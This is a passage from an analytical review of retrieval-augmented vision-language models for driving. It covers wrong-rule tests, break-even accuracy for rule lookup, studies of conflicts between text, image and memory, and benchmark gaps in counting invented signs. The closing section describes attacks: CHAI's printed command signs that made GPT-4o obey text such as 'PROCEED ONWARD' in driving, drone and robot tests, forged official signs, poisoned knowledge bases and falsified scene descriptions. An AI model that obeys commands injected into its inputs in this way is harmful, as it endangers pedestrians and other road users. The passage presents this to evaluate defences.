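### A rule from the wrong section

To imitate a failed search, the researchers replaced the relevant rule with one from another section of the same country's handbook. A question about turning might come with a rule about tolls. In another test, they gave the model the whole handbook and left it to find the relevant part. The next table covers the three models for which they published results for both tests. The overall figures in the last two columns are weighted averages of the published scores for the four types of question.

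| Model | No rule | Right rule | Wrong rule | Whole handbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 60.1 | 72.2 | 57.3 | 73.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.0 | 77.2 | 57.0 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.8 | 77.7 | 57.8 | 61.5 |

Accuracy was 15 to 20 points lower with the wrong rule than with the right one. The researchers conclude that models follow a supplied rule without checking it against the scene. They therefore argue for training the rules into the model, with a method called DriveOPD.

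Comparing the wrong rule with no rule supports a weaker conclusion. A model that noticed the mismatch and ignored the wrong rule would score about the same as it would with no rule. Overall, the three models scored only one to four points lower than they did with no rule. Most of the drop from the right rule to the wrong one therefore comes from losing useful information, and only a small part comes from being misled.

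The evidence of damage is clearer for some types of question. When the prompt included an irrelevant rule instead of no rule, InternVL3-8B's accuracy fell from about 76 to 65% on planning and from about 70 to 60% on prediction. Qwen3-VL-8B lost only about one point on planning, so this weakness varies between models.

Errors in a real lookup would be more misleading than a random handbook section, which usually has nothing to do with the question and often supports none of the options. An image search is more likely to return the rule for a similar sign, or another country's rule for the same sign. Such a rule would fit the question and support a specific wrong answer. The wrong options in this benchmark are often right in other countries, so testing with the equivalent foreign rule would be straightforward and much closer to a real failure.

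### Leaving the model to find the rule

Gemma3-12B and InternVL3-8B did as well with the whole handbook as with the hand-picked rule, although the researchers write in their summary that the untrained models got noticeably worse. Qwen3-VL-8B did get worse. Its accuracy fell from 83 to 51% on planning and from 79 to 50% on prediction, well below its results with no rule. Its perception score stayed at about 85%, so it could still find and use some of the text. The limit on answer length may have contributed to the drop if the long handbook led to long answers.

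Given this result, the other two models may not need a lookup by image. A system that knows its location could put all the local rules in the prompt, so an unreadable or misidentified sign would no longer lead to the wrong entry. But the benchmark's handbooks have only 20 short sections. A full traffic code with hundreds of signs wouldn't fit as easily, and reading it at every decision would take time.

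The paper also describes this test inconsistently. The main text refers to a handbook covering several countries, but the description of the prompts refers to one country's handbook. If the second description is right, the researchers had already chosen the right jurisdiction for the model. A car can do that from its position, so the test would still be realistic, but it would provide little evidence of whether a model can choose between conflicting national rules.

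### How many matches have to be right

These scores make it possible to estimate how accurate a search must be before it is worth using. Let a₀ be the model's accuracy with no rule, aR its accuracy with the right rule and aW its accuracy with a wrong one. If a share m of the matches is right, then

accuracy with retrieval = m · aR + (1 − m) · aW

Retrieval helps if this is greater than a₀. Subtracting aW from both sides and dividing by aR − aW gives the break-even point:

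m > (a₀ − aW) / (aR − aW)

The division assumes the right rule is better than the wrong one. If wrong rules do no harm, a₀ equals aW and any share of right matches above zero is enough. The table shows the formula's results for the three models.

| Model and questions | a₀ | aR | aW | Right matches needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B, all | 60.1 | 72.2 | 57.3 | 19% |
| InternVL3-8B, all | 61.0 | 77.2 | 57.0 | 20% |
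| Qwen3-VL-8B, all | 58.8 | 77.7 | 57.8 | 5% |
| Gemma3-12B, planning | 80.5 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 27% |
| InternVL3-8B, planning | 76.2 | 81.2 | 65.2 | 69% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, planning | 70.4 | 83.3 | 69.1 | 9% |

Over all questions, even a poor search would improve accuracy. For InternVL3-8B on planning, however, retrieval helps only if more than two matches in three are right, because the right rule raises accuracy by only 5 points while a wrong one lowers it by 11. SignRAG identified 82% of signs on the road correctly. If that rate applied here, InternVL3-8B's planning accuracy would be about 78%, two points higher than with no retrieval. In the earlier example with 1,000 frames, only 74 of the 135 returned rules (55%) were correct. At that rate, the model's planning accuracy would be about 74%, two points lower than with no retrieval.

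These calculations combine results from different systems and different pictures, so they only illustrate the method. The wrong-rule scores are also likely to be too high, for the reason given above. If a rule for a similar sign cut InternVL3-8B's planning accuracy to, say, 40% (an assumed figure), the break-even point would be (76.2 − 40) / (81.2 − 40), or about 88%, and SignRAG's 82% would no longer be enough.

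With a no-match threshold, the system sometimes returns no rule, and the model then answers with accuracy a₀. Retrieval neither helps nor hurts in those cases, so m now describes only the rules the system returns, and the break-even point stays the same. A strict threshold can therefore make an inaccurate search worthwhile, but it also reduces the number of questions on which retrieval can help.

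The formula is too optimistic if matches fail mainly on hard scenes, because it uses average accuracies, as if right and wrong matches were spread evenly over all scenes. In practice, a search does best on clear pictures of common signs, whose rules the model probably already knows. It is more likely to fail on rare or distant signs, where the right rule would help most. The made-up figures below show how much this can matter.

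| Scenes | Share of scenes | No rule | Right rule | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, common signs | 80% | 85 | 88 | 75 |
| Rare or distant signs | 20% | 30 | 70 | 20 |
| All scenes | 100% | 74 | 84.4 | 64 |

On these averages, retrieval breaks even when the search finds the right rule 49% of the time. If the search is right 75% of the time and its errors are spread evenly, accuracy rises from 74% to about 79%. But if the search is right equally often and its errors fall on every rare or distant sign and a few of the common ones, accuracy is 0.75 × 88 + 0.05 × 75 + 0.20 × 20, or 73.75%. This is slightly lower than without retrieval because the system never supplies the right rule for the rare or distant signs, where it would have added 40 points.

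To avoid this mistake, a designer should measure the three accuracies and the match rate separately for easy and hard scenes. The designer should also give more weight to the more dangerous errors, because the formula counts a needless stop and a failure to give way equally.

### When the text, the image and memory disagree

Whether a wrong rule does harm depends on how the model handles conflicts between the retrieved text, the image and what it learned in training, which researchers call its parametric knowledge, or memory. Recent studies have tested how models handle these conflicts, usually between two sources at a time and mostly in tasks other than driving.

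Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, tested whether VLMs answer from supplied text or from memory when the two conflict. They gave seven models a false statement about a celebrity, building or artwork, then asked about that subject, either by name or with a picture. They kept only cases in which the model recognised the subject and knew the true fact, so a true answer came from memory.

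Models often relied on memory more when the prompt showed a picture of the subject than when it gave the name. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B ignored the supplied text in 2% of cases with the name and 83% with a picture. When asked for the artist of a painting, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so in 4% of cases with the name and 52% with a picture. However, Gemma-3-27B followed the text almost equally often in both versions, and Ministral-3-8B gave the country from memory most of the time even with the name.

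To find the cause, Paraselli and colleagues switched off parts of three of the models. When a model reads a name, it can connect the name to the supplied statement early in its processing, and this weakens the layers that recall stored facts. Recognising a subject in a picture takes more layers, and by then the stored fact is already influencing the answer. Asking the model to reason step by step made little difference.

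For a traffic sign, this suggests that a model might keep using a remembered rule even when its prompt contains a different local rule, because it sees the sign instead of reading its name. Writing the detected sign's name next to the rule could make the model follow the text more closely, which would help if the rule matched the sign but would make a wrong match more harmful. The experiment used people, buildings and paintings, so both effects remain to be tested on signs. The Japan results in *GeoDrive-Bench* show that rule text can correct a model's wrong assumption about a pictured sign, at least on multiple-choice questions.

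The image can also override memory. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) showed two VLMs absurd scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun, and asked them to complete a sentence. Both models completed "The wolf is howling at the" with "moon" when they had no picture, but seeing the picture made "sun" more likely. Across more than 400 such scenes, the share of answers that agreed with common sense dropped to 27% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 24% for Gemma3-12B.

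Ortu and colleagues traced the conflict between the picture and common sense to a small set of attention heads in each model, the components that carry information from one part of the input to another. In LLaVA-NeXT, the 20 heads that most favoured what the picture showed directed about 60% of their attention to the image, compared with under 30% for the 20 that most favoured common sense. Changing the strength of these heads changed the answers, so they were at least partly responsible.

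This is encouraging for a model that expects a stop sign but sees something else. However, the odd object was the main subject of each picture, and the researchers kept only scenes in which the commonsense answer came first without the image. At the empty junction, the evidence against a stop sign is that none is there. The model has no striking object to attend to, so the image may have less influence than it did in these scenes.

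The third conflict, between text and image, has the least predictable outcome. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave 13 models two passages that supported different wrong answers, one as ordinary text and one as a picture of text. They scored each model's preference from −100 (it followed only the text) to +100 (it followed only the picture). On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored −69 when the picture came first and +74 when the text came first, so it mostly followed whichever source it received last. Eight of the 13 models reversed their preference in this way on that set, and six did on another.

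Telling the models to consider both sources didn't reliably make them weigh the two evenly. The instruction reduced the preference in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but in GPT-5.4 it changed an almost even score of 2 to 71, a strong preference for the picture. The pictures contained written passages, not street scenes, so these scores don't show which source a driving model would follow. It is still worth testing a rule prompt with the image before the text and after it, since the order alone might change what the agent does.

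A driving agent should trust the image on whether a sign is present and the text on what the sign means for the driver, so a general preference for one source is not enough. None of these experiments requires a model to use the two sources in this way.

### Supplying facts about the scene

Another way to prevent the conflict is to establish the facts about the scene before the model chooses an action. *DriveAction* tested how much this helps, using 2,610 driving situations from 148 Chinese cities. The correct actions were those the drivers took at the time, after people removed mistakes and illegal manoeuvres.

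For each situation, the benchmark splits the decision into smaller questions. With a traffic sign, the vision question is which sign is there, the language question is whether it affects the car, and the action question is what to do. The researchers asked the action question with the correct answers to the earlier questions in the prompt, or with some of those answers left out. Every version included the camera frames, navigation instruction and speeds, so results "without vision" are from prompts that lacked only the answers about the scene.

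When given both vision and language answers, the 12 models chose the right action about 91% of the time on average. Accuracy fell by 3.3 points without the vision answers, 4.1 without the language answers and 8.0 without either. The two separate losses add up to nearly the combined loss, which suggests that each kind of answer contributes something the other doesn't, since knowing which sign is present doesn't fully replace knowing whether it applies to the car.

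A rule lookup supplies neither of these facts, so the 8-point gain gives a rough idea of how much an agent could gain from better perception and from matching each sign to the right lane, separately from any rule text.

A car would have to produce these answers itself, and it would make mistakes. In separate tests of *DriveAction*'s vision questions about signs, accuracy ranged from 53 to 83% across models. The researchers supplied only correct answers, so the experiment has no equivalent of the wrong-rule test. Without a value for aW, we can't calculate how often the supplied facts must be right before they help. Telling a model that a sign is present when it isn't could do more harm than an irrelevant rule, because it answers a question that the model should use the image to answer.

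## Whether complete systems make fewer errors

A complete system has to find its own text, so it can't rely on a hand-picked rule or a correct description of the scene. Researchers have built several such systems for driving, along with some that improve the model's information without a search. Nearly all of them score better than the models they build on, but none of the main tests measures how often an agent invents a sign or a rule. The scores' relevance to hallucinated actions therefore depends on what each system looks up, what triggers the search, and what counts as an error in the test.

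### Searching for rules with the words of the question

*SafeDriveRAG* (Ye, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses traffic safety laws, driving guides and accident manuals collected from the internet, about 1.32 million tokens of text. The system splits these documents into passages of up to 1,200 tokens and links each passage to the main things it mentions. When a question about a driving scene arrives, a VLM picks out its keywords. The system finds the stored items that best match them, follows the links to related items, and adds the best five items and three passages to the prompt.

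The search uses the words of the question, not the camera image, so it works only if the question mentions its subject. For example, "What rule applies here and what should you do?" has no words that would lead the search to the yield rule rather than any other.

Ye and colleagues tested five VLMs of up to 7 billion parameters on their own benchmark of 228,000 questions. With retrieval, the average score rose by 4.73 points on questions about accident videos, 8.79 on pictures of rare hazards, and 14.57 on general safety knowledge. This order is consistent with the text mainly supplying missing knowledge, since laws and driving guides can contain the meaning of a sign but not the events in a particular video. The researchers also blame input length, because the video and the retrieved text together were too long for some of these small models.

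The gain on general knowledge may be larger in this test than in a real car. The researchers drew the reference texts and the test questions from the same collection of documents, using its safety guides for the retrieval store and its driving tests for the evaluation. A model with the guides in its prompt is therefore much like a student taking an open-book exam.

Retrieval improved all five models on multiple-choice questions with one right answer, by 6 to 14 points. On questions with several right answers, where a model had to give all of them, three of the five got worse, by 0.5 to 3 points. One possible reason is that a retrieved passage supports one option so clearly that the model misses the other correct ones. The published scores don't separate correct options left out from wrong options added, so they can't show whether the retrieved text led models to make false claims.

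The two scores for written answers are even worse measures of hallucinations. ROUGE measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "There is no stop sign at this junction". The false answer "There is a stop sign at this junction" shares seven of its eight words with the reference and gets 0.88 on the single-word version of ROUGE. The correct answer "Nothing is posted here" shares one word and gets 0.17. SemScore compares the embeddings of the answer and the reference. It gives more weight to meaning, but two sentences about the same sign can still have similar embeddings when one of them denies that the sign exists.

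In a smaller test on general safety knowledge, Ye and colleagues compared their linked store with a plain search for similar passages. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 62.07% with the links and 60.18% without them, and the search with links took about 19 times as long. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having relevant text, linked or not. They didn't test irrelevant passages, which would have shown how much a bad search lowers the score.

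### Searching for rules with a description of the scene

*Driving with Regulation* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents DriveReg, in which a VLM describes the scene in the camera images, especially signs, road users and lane markings, and then writes a search query. Each city has its own store of local regulations, state or national laws and driver's manuals, and Boston's also includes court cases and driving norms. The search takes the five paragraphs most similar to the query, drops any with a similarity below 0.28, and picks the most relevant sentences from the rest. GPT-4o then receives the description, the rules and a list of possible actions, and judges whether each action is legal and whether it is safe.

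The system uses the same description to search for rules and to make its decision. If the description included an invented stop sign, the search would retrieve the stop-sign rule, and GPT-4o would also read that the sign was there. GPT-4o receives only text at this step, so it can't check the description against the image. Cai and colleagues report similar failures, in which the VLM mistook solid lane markings for broken ones.

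DriveReg measured the effect of the rules alone on 360 written scenarios, which exclude perception errors because they use no camera images. The rules raised GPT-4o's accuracy in judging which actions were legal from 91% to 93% on ordinary scenarios and from 86% to 95% on hard ones, which involved region-specific rules or at least three rules at once. Four other language models gained 1 to 5 points on the ordinary scenarios and 7 to 12 on the hard ones. With DriveReg's own instructions for reasoning about the rules, GPT-4o reached 98% on the ordinary scenarios and 99% on the hard ones. So the rules helped most where the models were least likely to know the law, as with the Japanese signs in *GeoDrive-Bench*.

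The search itself was tested on 20 of the hard Boston scenarios and found every rule that the annotators considered relevant in all of them. Three other search methods did so in 50 to 60% of the scenarios. Twenty successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. The measure also ignores irrelevant rules in the results, which could mislead the model.

The most relevant test used 140 real scenes with camera images. The table gives the percentage of actions that each system judged correctly.

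| City | Legality, GPT-4o | Legality, DriveReg | Safety, GPT-4o | Safety, DriveReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 86 | 94 | 91 | 92 |
| Los Angeles | 91 | 95 | 93 | 93 |
| Singapore | 84 | 91 | 89 | 93 |

Wrong judgments about legality fell by roughly half in each city, which is good evidence that the whole system applies local law more accurately than GPT-4o alone. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the baseline lacked both the rules and DriveReg's reasoning instructions. With 140 scenes across three cities, a difference of a few points in one city probably reflects a handful of judgments.

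Two features of the test make invented signs hard to detect. The researchers chose scenes in which traffic rules clearly affected what the car should do, so there was no equivalent of the empty junction. The list of actions includes turning, changing lanes and going forward at various speeds, but not stopping, so an imagined stop sign could only show up as a lawful action marked illegal. The accuracy figure counts that error together with the opposite one, marking an illegal action as lawful.

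Cai and colleagues also ran DriveReg in a car in Los Angeles while a human drove. They describe its decisions as reliable and show two correct ones, one at a junction with a "No Turn on Red" sign, but give no separate score for these drives. A decision took about one second, or two with written reasons. Two seconds is half of SignRAG's average time per sign.

### Searching for similar scenes with a picture

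The next two systems search with images, as the junction example requires, but they retrieve an earlier scene instead of a rule. RAD (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) stores 20,000 scenes from the nuScenes dataset, each with the action that the driver took. For a new scene, it uses a model called BLIP-2 to compute embeddings of the front camera image and of a map-like view from above, weights the two equally, and retrieves the single closest scene. The VLM is then given both scenes and the earlier driver's action, and chooses from a list of actions such as "slow down" or "change lane to the left".

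The researchers tested four VLMs on 4,000 other scenes, with and without retrieval, and with and without extra training in judging distances and positions. The table shows how often, as a percentage, the model chose exactly what the driver did.

| Model | Alone | With retrieval | Trained | Trained, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-2-2B | 21.9 | 21.5 | 15.4 | 26.1 |
| Qwen-VL-2.5-3B | 13.2 | 12.4 | 21.6 | 25.4 |
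| Qwen-VL-2-7B | 28.7 | 34.0 | 29.1 | 34.5 |
| Qwen-VL-2.5-7B | 28.5 | 35.8 | 34.8 | 41.0 |

Retrieval raised the scores of the two larger models by 5 and 7 points and slightly lowered those of the smaller ones. After the extra training, retrieval helped all four. A small model may be unable to tell which of several pictures shows the current scene, and the training made the models more familiar with overhead views.

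With retrieval, the 2B model's macro-F1 rose from 0.036 to 0.105, although its exact-match accuracy stayed about the same. Macro-F1 is an average that gives rare actions as much weight as common ones. The low score without retrieval suggests that the model had been giving the same few answers almost regardless of the scene, and the retrieved example seems to have led it to use others.

The way the scenes were divided could have made retrieval look better than it is. All 34,000 scenes used for the store, the training and the test come from the 1,000 recorded drives in nuScenes, so many must show the same street only moments apart. Wang and colleagues give the size of each group but don't say whether they kept each drive within one group. If they didn't, the closest stored scene would often come from the same drive as the test scene and have nearly the same action. A car on a new road would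 not have such a close match. It would also be useful to know how often the retrieved action is correct by itself, because if copying it scored about 41%, the best VLM in the table would be no more accurate than copying.

The test also has no version with a randomly chosen scene or with more than one scene. A random scene would show whether the models benefit from a similar example or from any example. The recorded driver's action is used as the right answer, so when the driver went straight on, a cautious stop and a dangerous acceleration count as equally wrong.

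### What one more example can teach

Much of the same team had earlier built *RAC3* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a system for unusual road scenes. It stores 4,884 pictures of such scenes with written descriptions. It compares a new picture with both the stored pictures and the stored texts, adds the two rankings together and retrieves the best entry. The VLM then receives a prompt containing the retrieved scene, its description and an instruction to work through the new scene in the same way, step by step.

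RAC3 was tested on CODA-LM, a benchmark in which models describe scenes and give driving advice for 500 test images. GPT-4 grades each answer against a reference, and people correct the grades where GPT-4 seems to have hallucinated. Qwen2.5-7B scored 47.88 out of 100 alone and 74.46 with RAC3.

It is unclear how much of this gain of nearly 27 points came from retrieval. RAC3 also changes the prompt, and a rival method that used GPT-4 with step-by-step prompts and no retrieval scored 71.39. GPT-4 is a different model, so this doesn't prove that prompting alone would do as much for Qwen. The stored descriptions also come from the same dataset as the reference answers, so any of them would show the model roughly how long a good answer is, how it is structured and what sort of object it should mention. Wang and colleagues didn't run a test with random entries, which would be needed to separate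 this benefit from that of finding a similar scene.

Both kinds of scene description got worse as the number of retrieved scenes rose from one to three, while driving advice was best with three. On a server with four GPUs, advice took 6.3 seconds with one scene and 22 seconds with three, and descriptions took longer still. The search took less than a hundredth of a second, so the delay comes from the model reading the scenes and writing its answer. Even at the fastest setting, a car moving at 50 km/h would travel about 87 metres before the advice arrived.

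Of these studies, RAC3 also comes closest to testing whether a system can look up a sign's meaning by its picture. At a junction in Shanghai, a red cross above the road meant that the lane ahead was closed and that traffic should move to the left. The VLM misread it as a signal to stop, as did most human drivers seeing it for the first time. The store held nothing similar, so retrieval didn't help. The researchers corrected the description by hand and added it to the store with the picture. When the model was later shown a similar signal, it retrieved the new entry and explained the signal correctly. In eight of ten pairs of scenes, a corrected entry fixed the mistake in the second scene.

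This is encouraging because the model used an explanation that the picture alone didn't supply. But ten pairs is a small sample, and all of them had a correct entry for the model to find. Nobody tested whether the new entries caused mistakes elsewhere, such as at an ordinary red light that resembled the red cross.

Updating the store can also preserve the system's errors. When nobody intervenes, the system adds its own answers to the store along with the new pictures. An invented stop sign could then become part of an entry, which the system would retrieve as fact at the next similar junction. A store of rules would be safer if it accepted only entries that a person has approved.

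### Telling the model what the detectors found

Some researchers supply the missing information without a similarity search. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (Schmidt, Nazar and colleagues, 2025) describes TLS-Assist, which uses one detector for traffic lights and another for five types of sign. The system uses a fixed table to turn each detection into a short instruction, such as "Red light ahead, stop the vehicle!", and adds it to the driving model's prompt. It leaves the prompt unchanged if the detectors find nothing.

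The researchers added TLS-Assist to two driving models, LMDrive and BEVDriver, and tested them in CARLA. In this closed-loop simulation, each action changes what the car sees next, so a mistake can affect the rest of the drive. As in the earlier CARLA tests, the driving score combines progress along the route with penalties.

| Added to the prompt | LMDrive | BEVDriver |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.38 | 44.70 |
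| Traffic lights only | 46.08 | 48.69 |
| Signs only | 43.38 | 46.39 |
| Both | 42.57 | 48.12 |

The largest gain, 14% in relative terms, came from giving LMDrive only traffic light information. The full system improved LMDrive by about 5% and BEVDriver by nearly 8%. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that two messages at once may be redundant or contradictory and distract the model. If so, an accurate rule could also make driving worse if it repeats or contradicts another message in the prompt.

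With both messages, LMDrive ran 28% fewer red lights and ignored 81% fewer stop signs. The reductions for BEVDriver were 56% and 33%. These figures count only failures to stop. The simulator doesn't directly penalise a car for stopping at a sign that isn't there, but the car loses time. Timeouts could therefore give at most a hint of needless stops, since they can also have other causes. With both messages, timeouts halved for BEVDriver and hardly changed for LMDrive. They rose by 8% when LMDrive received only messages about lights and by 12% when it received only messages about signs.

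These results depend on very good detectors. The sign detector was trained on sign symbols pasted onto CARLA backgrounds and had an F1 score of 0.999 on images made the same way. It would make more mistakes on real roads, and its messages don't indicate uncertainty. When several traffic lights are visible, the system uses the majority color, or red in a tie, so it could give the car a signal meant for another lane. VLADriver-RAG, which retrieves whole driving situations, also improved driving in CARLA, but on different routes and with a different model, so the two gains can't be ranked.

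*Logic-RAG* (Kabir, Reza and Billah, 2025) retrieves facts about the scene. Perception programs track the objects in ten video frames and record statements such as "vehicle 2 is on the left" and "the distance between vehicles 1 and 2 is decreasing". A language model translates the question into the same logical form, and an inference program works out the answer from the facts.

On 645 questions about simulated scenes, GPT-4V was right 54% of the time and Claude 3.5 57%. Both reached 82% when their prompts included Logic-RAG's conclusions, the same as Logic-RAG alone. Their scores also matched Logic-RAG's on every type of question, which suggests that the models repeated the conclusions they were given. Logic-RAG answered every question correctly when it was given the true facts instead of the perception programs' output, so its errors came from faulty perception. The two models also received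 the video frames but did not measurably correct those errors.

Giving the models the facts without the conclusions raised accuracy to 69 and 72%. But GPT-4V's accuracy on simple questions about objects fell from 78 to 70%. Logic-RAG answered 82% of these correctly from the same facts, so GPT-4V seems to have had trouble using them. A rule lookup can therefore lower a model's score on questions it already handles fairly well, even when the retrieved text is mostly accurate.

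Kabir and colleagues report that Logic-RAG alone reached 91% accuracy on 100 questions about real driving videos, compared with 71 and 74% for the two VLMs. They didn't combine it with the VLMs on these videos. They based their questions mainly on objects present in the frames, so a model had few chances to describe something that wasn't there.

### Training the rules into the model

A model that already knows the local rules needs no search for them. DriveOPD, the training method that accompanies *GeoDrive-Bench*, uses one VLM in two roles. The teacher receives the scene, the question and a handbook of local rules with the country's name removed. The student receives only the scene and the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards those of the teacher. In simplified form, training reduces

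Σₜ D( p(yₜ | scene, question, y₁…yₜ₋₁), p(yₜ | handbook, scene, question, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

where y is the student's own answer and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Since the student practises on answers that it wrote itself, it learns to correct the mistakes it tends to make.

Without any rule in the prompt, the trained models did about as well as the original models did with the right rule, or better. InternVL3-8B rose from 61% to roughly 77% or more. The trained models also handled irrelevant rules in the prompt better. Training is therefore attractive where a search would often fail, such as when signs are distant or damaged.

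But the benchmark's questions came from country handbooks like the one the teacher reads, so the test measures knowledge of those rules more than of traffic law in general. Updating the rules also means retraining the model, and an engineer can't look up which clause led to a decision. This kind of training does little to stop the model from inventing signs, because the teacher sees the same picture with the same visual abilities as the student. If the teacher reports a stop sign at an empty junction, the student will learn to do the same.

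### What the scores leave out

The table groups the results by type of evidence, from answering questions to driving on a real road. The last column gives each test's closest measure to a count of hallucinations. Scores from different rows are not comparable.

| Evidence | System | What the model gains | Score without and with it | Closest to a count of inventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | SafeDriveRAG | Safety law and guides | 53.1 → 60.2 (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | Questions with several right answers |
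| Question answering | RAC3 | A similar scene and its description | 47.9 → 74.5 (Qwen2.5-7B) | Ten pairs of scenes with a known misreading |
| Question answering | Logic-RAG | Facts about the scene | 54 → 82 (GPT-4V) | None |
| Question answering | DriveOPD | Rules learned in training | 61 → about 77 or more (InternVL3-8B) | None |
| Recorded driving | DriveReg | Local traffic regulations | 86 → 94 (legality, Boston) | Lawful actions judged illegal, not reported separately |
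| Recorded driving | RAD | A similar scene and its action | 34.8 → 41.0 (trained 7B model) | None |
| Closed-loop simulation | TLS-Assist | Detected lights and signs | 40.4 → 42.6 (LMDrive), 44.7 → 48.1 (BEVDriver) | Routes that ran out of time |
| Real road | DriveReg | Local traffic regulations | No score | None |

The strongest evidence about rule text comes from written scenarios and recorded scenes, in which DriveReg's model does not control a car. The closed-loop results show that extra text can change what a car does, but the text in those tests comes from a detector and a fixed table. No system in the report's table finds a rule by comparing images and then drives with it.

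Accuracy can also rise while inventions become more common. Suppose a test has 90 junctions with a sign and 10 without. A model alone answers correctly at 60 of the junctions with signs and invents a sign at 3 of those without, so it is right 67 times. When the model is given a search that always returns something, it answers correctly at 75 of the junctions with signs but invents a sign at 8 of those without, so it is right 77 times. Such a system would score well on a test with few sign-free junctions, and a test with none wouldn't detect the additional inventions at all.

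Researchers could count some of these errors without collecting new data. DriveReg's dataset has a label for every action, so its results could list the lawful actions it forbade separately from the illegal ones it allowed. RAD's answers would show how often a model chose to stop where the driver carried on, and whether the retrieved scene made that more or less common. Since CARLA keeps a record of every sign, light and vehicle, a program could count the stops in the TLS-Assist runs that none of these explains.

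## Attacks through signs, images and the knowledge base

The errors described so far are accidental. An attacker can choose the place, the moment and the mistake, so ordinary error rates are a poor guide to what an attack could achieve. In a system that looks up rules by image, an attacker could put misleading text in the street, alter the image that the model and the search receive, or add false entries to the knowledge base. Retrieved rule text may help against a forged command, but it can also make a forged sign more convincing.

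### Commands written on signs

A VLM that can read road signs can also read other text on a sign. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether printed commands could change the decisions of vehicles and drones. They assumed an attacker who can't touch the vehicle or its software, but knows the agent's instructions and can test signs on the same model beforehand. Simple home-made signs sometimes failed. For example, GPT-4o still stopped for people on a crossing. The researchers then used software to search for wording and colours that worked across many pictures of a scene.

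The experiments used two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, on three tasks. In the driving task, the model received six camera images, answered a list of questions from DriveLM and chose an action. The images were real street photographs from nuScenes with the sign added digitally, and the test involved no actual driving. In the landing task, the model received simulated aerial views and chose between an empty roof and a crowded one. In the tracking task, it had to decide whether a car belonged to a particular police department.

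The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted, as a percentage. These pictures were not used to design the signs.

| Task | GPT-4o, no forged sign | GPT-4o, forged sign | InternVL2.5, no forged sign | InternVL2.5, forged sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving (DriveLM) | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Drone landing | 0.0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| Tracking a car | 0.0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |

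On the pictures used to design the signs, GPT-4o's rates were 81.8% for driving and 72.8% for landing. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* gives 68.1% for landing, which probably comes from an earlier version of the paper.

InternVL2.5 chose the driving action the attacker wanted a third of the time even with no forged sign in view, so the sign raised that rate by only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes without a forged sign but far more with one. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's vulnerability to its better reading of text, which suggests that making an agent better at reading signs could also make it easier for an attacker to command. All the rates come from little more than a hundred images and from models released in 2024.

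Two further tests used a flight simulator and a small robot car instead of prepared pictures. In the simulator, a drone using a VLM always landed on the safer of two roofs when there was no sign, but it chose the hazardous roof in 92% of runs when the researchers put a sign on it. In the other test, a second robot blocked the car's path, and the researchers placed printed signs in front of the car. GPT-4o gave the command to go forward in about 88% of cases when the sign was on the obstacle and 93% when it stood to the side, compared with 4% without a sign.

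In one robot test, GPT-4o's written reasoning mentioned both the obstacle and the risk of a collision. It still took the words "PROCEED ONWARD" to suggest that moving forward was safe. The model read the sign correctly, but it invented a rule that gave the sign authority.

### What official rule text can contradict

Suppose a forged board shows a command to proceed while people are on a crossing. No official sign looks like the board, so a search with a suitable no-match threshold should return nothing for it. But the model still receives the full camera frame, which includes the board. If the crossing has its own sign, the search may return the rule about giving way to pedestrians, and the prompt will then contain official text that contradicts the forged command.

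Putting the correct rule in the prompt could help, since models often defer to rule text there. But in the robot test, GPT-4o had already recognised a good reason to stop and disregarded it. In another example from Burbano and colleagues, GPT-4o had a real stop sign in view but abandoned its decision to stop when it saw a forged sign with an instruction to turn left. It would be useful to repeat these tests with the correct rule in the prompt, and this would need little new material because the researchers have released their code and images.

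A lookup that starts from signs also can't help when the danger has no sign, as with the robot blocking the corridor. A designer could add an instruction to every prompt that only signs in the official catalogue count as commands, but the agent might then ignore a road worker's hand-written board. Burbano and colleagues make a similar objection to filtering out text in images. They also point out that an agent can demand proof of identity only where it knows in advance who may give it orders, which isn't the case on a public street.

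Retrieval is weakest when the attacker copies an official sign. If someone puts up a convincing stop sign at the empty junction, the search finds the right entry with high similarity and returns the genuine rule. Every component has worked correctly, but the car stops where no law requires it to. A careful human driver would probably stop too, so this isn't a hallucinated action. A forged limit of 100 on a road where the limit is 50 would be much more dangerous, and the official text would support it. A map of known signs could show that the sign is unexpected, but it would also lack genuine temporary signs.

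In *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks*, Song, Ozmen and colleagues (2024) tested a similar situation, in which the stored material is sound but the agent's view of the scene is false. They attacked four driving agents that receive written descriptions of the scene. In one case, they changed a stop sign in the description to a 100 km/h speed limit. One of the agents, Agent-Driver, looked up a similar scene from ordinary driving, where keeping its speed had been right. This accurate record supported the wrong action, and the agent carried on at 43 km/h.

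Agent-Driver and DiLu, the two agents with such a memory, crashed or broke traffic rules in 72% and 76% of 46 scenarios with false, missing or mislabelled objects. The other two did so in 30% and 59%. Memory may not explain the gap, because DiLu also lacked information about earlier moments in the scene. The gap was much smaller in 20 scenarios where the attack shifted an object's apparent position. The two agents with memory each failed in 75% of these, and the other two in 60% and 80%.

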